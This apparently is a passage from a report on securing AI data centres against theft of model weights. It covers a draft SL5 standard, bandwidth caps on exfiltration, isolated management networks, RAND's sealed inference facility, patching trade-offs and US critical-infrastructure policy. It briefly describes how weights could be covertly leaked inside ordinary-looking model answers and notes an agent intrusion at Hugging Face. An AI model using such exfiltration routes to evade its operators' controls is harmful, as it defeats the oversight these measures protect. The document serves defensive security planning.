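Levels like these, which resemble those of IEC 62443, help a company decide how much protection a model needs. It is harder to verify that a data centre meets such a level than that it follows a list of measures, because an inspector can check that a door has two locks but not that it would keep out every state. A data centre can also drop a level if attackers improve, even if its own security hasn't changed.

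Someone therefore has to turn each level into specific requirements. The agenda for NIST's (2026) July workshop lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 Task Force's draft. IAPS also wants a standard in stages, starting with today's best practice. It expects companies to spend too little on security without outside pressure, because a theft can harm national security and other companies as well as the victim. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the highest level.

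### What SL5 would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the SL5 security requirements, written for the SL5 Task Force. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. Its main intended user is a company close to automating its own AI research.

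Such a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network could cover several sites, but traffic between them would pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic. Inside this network, "weight enclaves" would contain the machines that need direct access to the model's weights. Only tested and signed code could run in the enclaves, and nobody could write and run code there interactively. AI models could still design experiments and run them in confined environments outside the enclaves.

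Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. If the weights occupy *S* bytes and the limit is *B* bits per second, copying them out takes at least

8*S*/*B* seconds.

At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte out takes 93 days. The same limit allows about 31,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. That is enough to answer about 1,400 people at once at 22 tokens per second, the speed Watson and colleagues measured for a single request to a large model. A service with 140,000 simultaneous users would need 100 megabits per second, and a thief could then copy the terabyte in 22 hours. A bandwidth limit therefore protects a model used inside a company much better than a popular public one.

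A thief might also hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to check inference that would increase the time covert theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years. Neither defence helps much with small secrets because, as IAPS points out, a person can memorise an algorithm, though not a terabyte of weights.

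Limiting outgoing traffic makes training across several sites very difficult. If two enclaves exchanged a terabyte of gradients at every step, each step would take three months at one megabit per second. Thiergart and colleagues would allow larger transfers only on encrypted drives that staff carry between sites. They accept that this restriction may make such training impossible, or at least require very different methods.

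The building would add further delays. Its secure areas would be shielded against radio leaks, following US rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets. At least two people with the company's highest clearance would have to be there at all times, and would escort anyone without it. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails every day, sometimes every hour, so these rules would affect many repairs.

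Some of the draft's requirements can't yet be met with money alone. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that resist physical tampering and protect their memory even from the server they are installed in, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of that memory protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that leading firms estimate hardware able to resist tampering by states will take 18 months to four years to develop. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and no known method reliably detects malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker.

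Thiergart (2025) said in *Security* that the task force wanted to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. The 2026 draft sets a target of 2028 or 2029, when a company should be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to. It thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO for contributing, but says this does not imply endorsement. Their help does not commit either company to SL5. The draft draws on expert workshops and established government standards, but not on tests of a complete SL5 data centre.

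### The management network as the most sensitive tier

An air gap keeps outsiders away, but an insider or a compromised component could still reach the systems that manage the machines. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating these management systems as "Tier-0", a corporate computing term for systems whose takeover gives an intruder control of everything else.

Operators can't easily inspect training traffic because of its volume, but they have a better chance of controlling management traffic, which is much lighter and needs to reach fewer destinations. The foundation advises them to isolate the management network, restrict access to the BMCs, monitor what they can, vet firmware suppliers and set rules for updates. It also recommends strong protection for stored checkpoints.

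These recommendations come from a survey of existing security standards, not from experiments. They apply to training centres with a single owner and user, but the audit of GPU clouds suggests that shared data centres need them at least as much, because some providers left their management networks open to tenants.

Isolation can slow repairs if an administrator has to go through extra steps to reach a machine. In an outage, the operator also needs a way into the management network that doesn't depend on the systems that have failed. That emergency route needs the same protection as the normal one, or an intruder will use it instead.

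### RAND's data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that would run models but not train them. The facility would divide its systems into strictly separate partitions and use data diodes, the one-way connections that CISA recommends for some industrial control systems. An inference service must receive prompts and send answers, so it would need a separate channel for each direction. Engineers could restrict each channel to one kind of message.

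RAND also wants engineers to formally verify the protocols between partitions. A formal proof can show that a component handles every possible input correctly, not just those tested, as long as the specification is right and the hardware behaves as assumed. For example, engineers could prove that no message can make a filter release more than its limit of 1,000 characters at a time.

Such proofs become much harder as software grows. RAND therefore proposes purpose-built components with as few features as possible, designed from the overall concept down to the circuits. The software would stay fixed, which also preserves the proofs, because even a small change can invalidate one.

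These restrictions are easier to impose on inference than on training or research. Once a company has finished a model, it can run the same program for months, whereas researchers constantly change their code. Inference also sends little data across the boundary. At four bytes per token, a 500-token answer is 2 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as large as 500 million answers. Training, by contrast, requires huge datasets from outside, any of which may contain malicious material.

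The size of the protected system also matters. Watson and colleagues served a 405-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs across two nodes. A large training job connects thousands of tightly coupled GPUs, so there is much more to verify. For inference, an operator can add capacity by building separate copies of a small, verified system.

A limited task may even allow simpler chips. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a research project to build an accelerator that can perform only the operations needed for inference, with no general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy the weights. Such a chip would be far too restrictive for researchers who want to try new kinds of model.

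Even some inference services would be hard to run in a sealed facility. Many look up current documents while they answer, and AI agents may need to use outside tools. The facility could store copies of some documents, but it could not have a live connection to the internet. Sealing it also would not protect the weights if the company kept another copy on a weakly protected training cluster, because a thief could steal that copy instead.

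RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the design's restrictions make it unsuitable for general use. RAND says operators could build one now with proven technology, but also calls for detailed design work and prototypes. Until someone builds a prototype, nobody can measure how much speed the design loses or what it costs to run. The claim that operators could build it now also has to be reconciled with the estimates for tamper-resistant hardware. Guards and strict limits on access might make up for less resistant chips, but security would then depend more on the people allowed inside.

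### The objection that separation slows work and patching

Strict separation slows down companies that are racing to build better models. An engineer who can't log in from a laptop or try a quick change will take longer to find a fault. Software on an isolated network also can't update itself, so someone has to bring in each patch, test it and have it signed. Meanwhile, as Guo and Tomlinson note, the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it has been getting shorter.

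Stopping a cluster to install a patch is expensive. At $3 per GPU per hour, 16,384 idle GPUs cost about $1.2 million a day. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time may also make an operator hesitate to shut down a cluster over a suspected intrusion.

Thiergart and colleagues respond by applying the strictest rules only to work that needs the weights. Outside the enclaves, researchers can try out new code quickly in confined environments. This helps with many experiments, but fine-tuning a model or studying its internals requires access to the weights, so researchers doing that work would have to wait for each new program to pass testing and be signed.

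The objection about patches is weaker. A system with less software needs fewer patches, and an attacker can't directly exploit a flaw they can't reach. But an isolated system still needs some patching. The agents at Hugging Face got in through a channel that the company had deliberately opened to its users, and an isolated inference centre would still have to accept prompts. Its operator should therefore prioritise patches for the programs that handle them.

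Careful planning can reduce the interruptions caused by patching. An inference service can update one copy of its system while the others answer requests. A training cluster is harder to patch this way, but spare nodes and fast recovery help. NIST's draft recommends both as protection against faults.

IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that for some features it is the only option. A company can decide later how to run its enclaves, but it can't easily shield a finished building or add missing security features to chips it has already bought. The SL5 Task Force therefore began with the requirements that take years to prepare. This lets companies put off some of the daily inconvenience of the security measures, but they have to pay for construction before they know whether they will need it.

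### Whether US law treats data centres as critical infrastructure

As of June 2026, the United States did not treat AI data centres as their own critical infrastructure sector. NSM-22, a presidential memorandum of April 2024, names 16 critical sectors and assigns a federal agency to each. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), AI data centres fall under several of these sectors, with different agencies and rules. No single agency is responsible for analysing the risks to them or leading the response to an attack, and no general federal rule requires background checks for their staff. However, data centres that host federal systems must meet government security requirements.

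The American Security Project wants to make AI data centres the 17th US critical infrastructure sector, with minimum standards for physical and computer security. ARI (2026) argues for designating the whole AI sector. It also calls for more research into infrastructure security and more information sharing between companies and government.

Another gap, according to IAPS, is that most AI companies don't have to tell the government about security incidents. It notes that OpenAI chose not to report a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the intruder had acted alone. IAPS wants the government to include AI data centres in a planned reporting rule for critical infrastructure. Companies could then learn from attacks on their competitors, which they might otherwise never hear about.

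The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States needs to spend at least $2 billion more than planned on defending data centres, and at least $500 billion more on computing capacity. The $2 billion is small by comparison, but it is not an estimate of what SL5 would cost.

Giving AI data centres their own sector would put one agency in charge, but officials would still have to decide what protection to require. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for security standards for data centres used by the military and intelligence services. Nearly a year later, the American Security Project reported that the standards did not yet exist.
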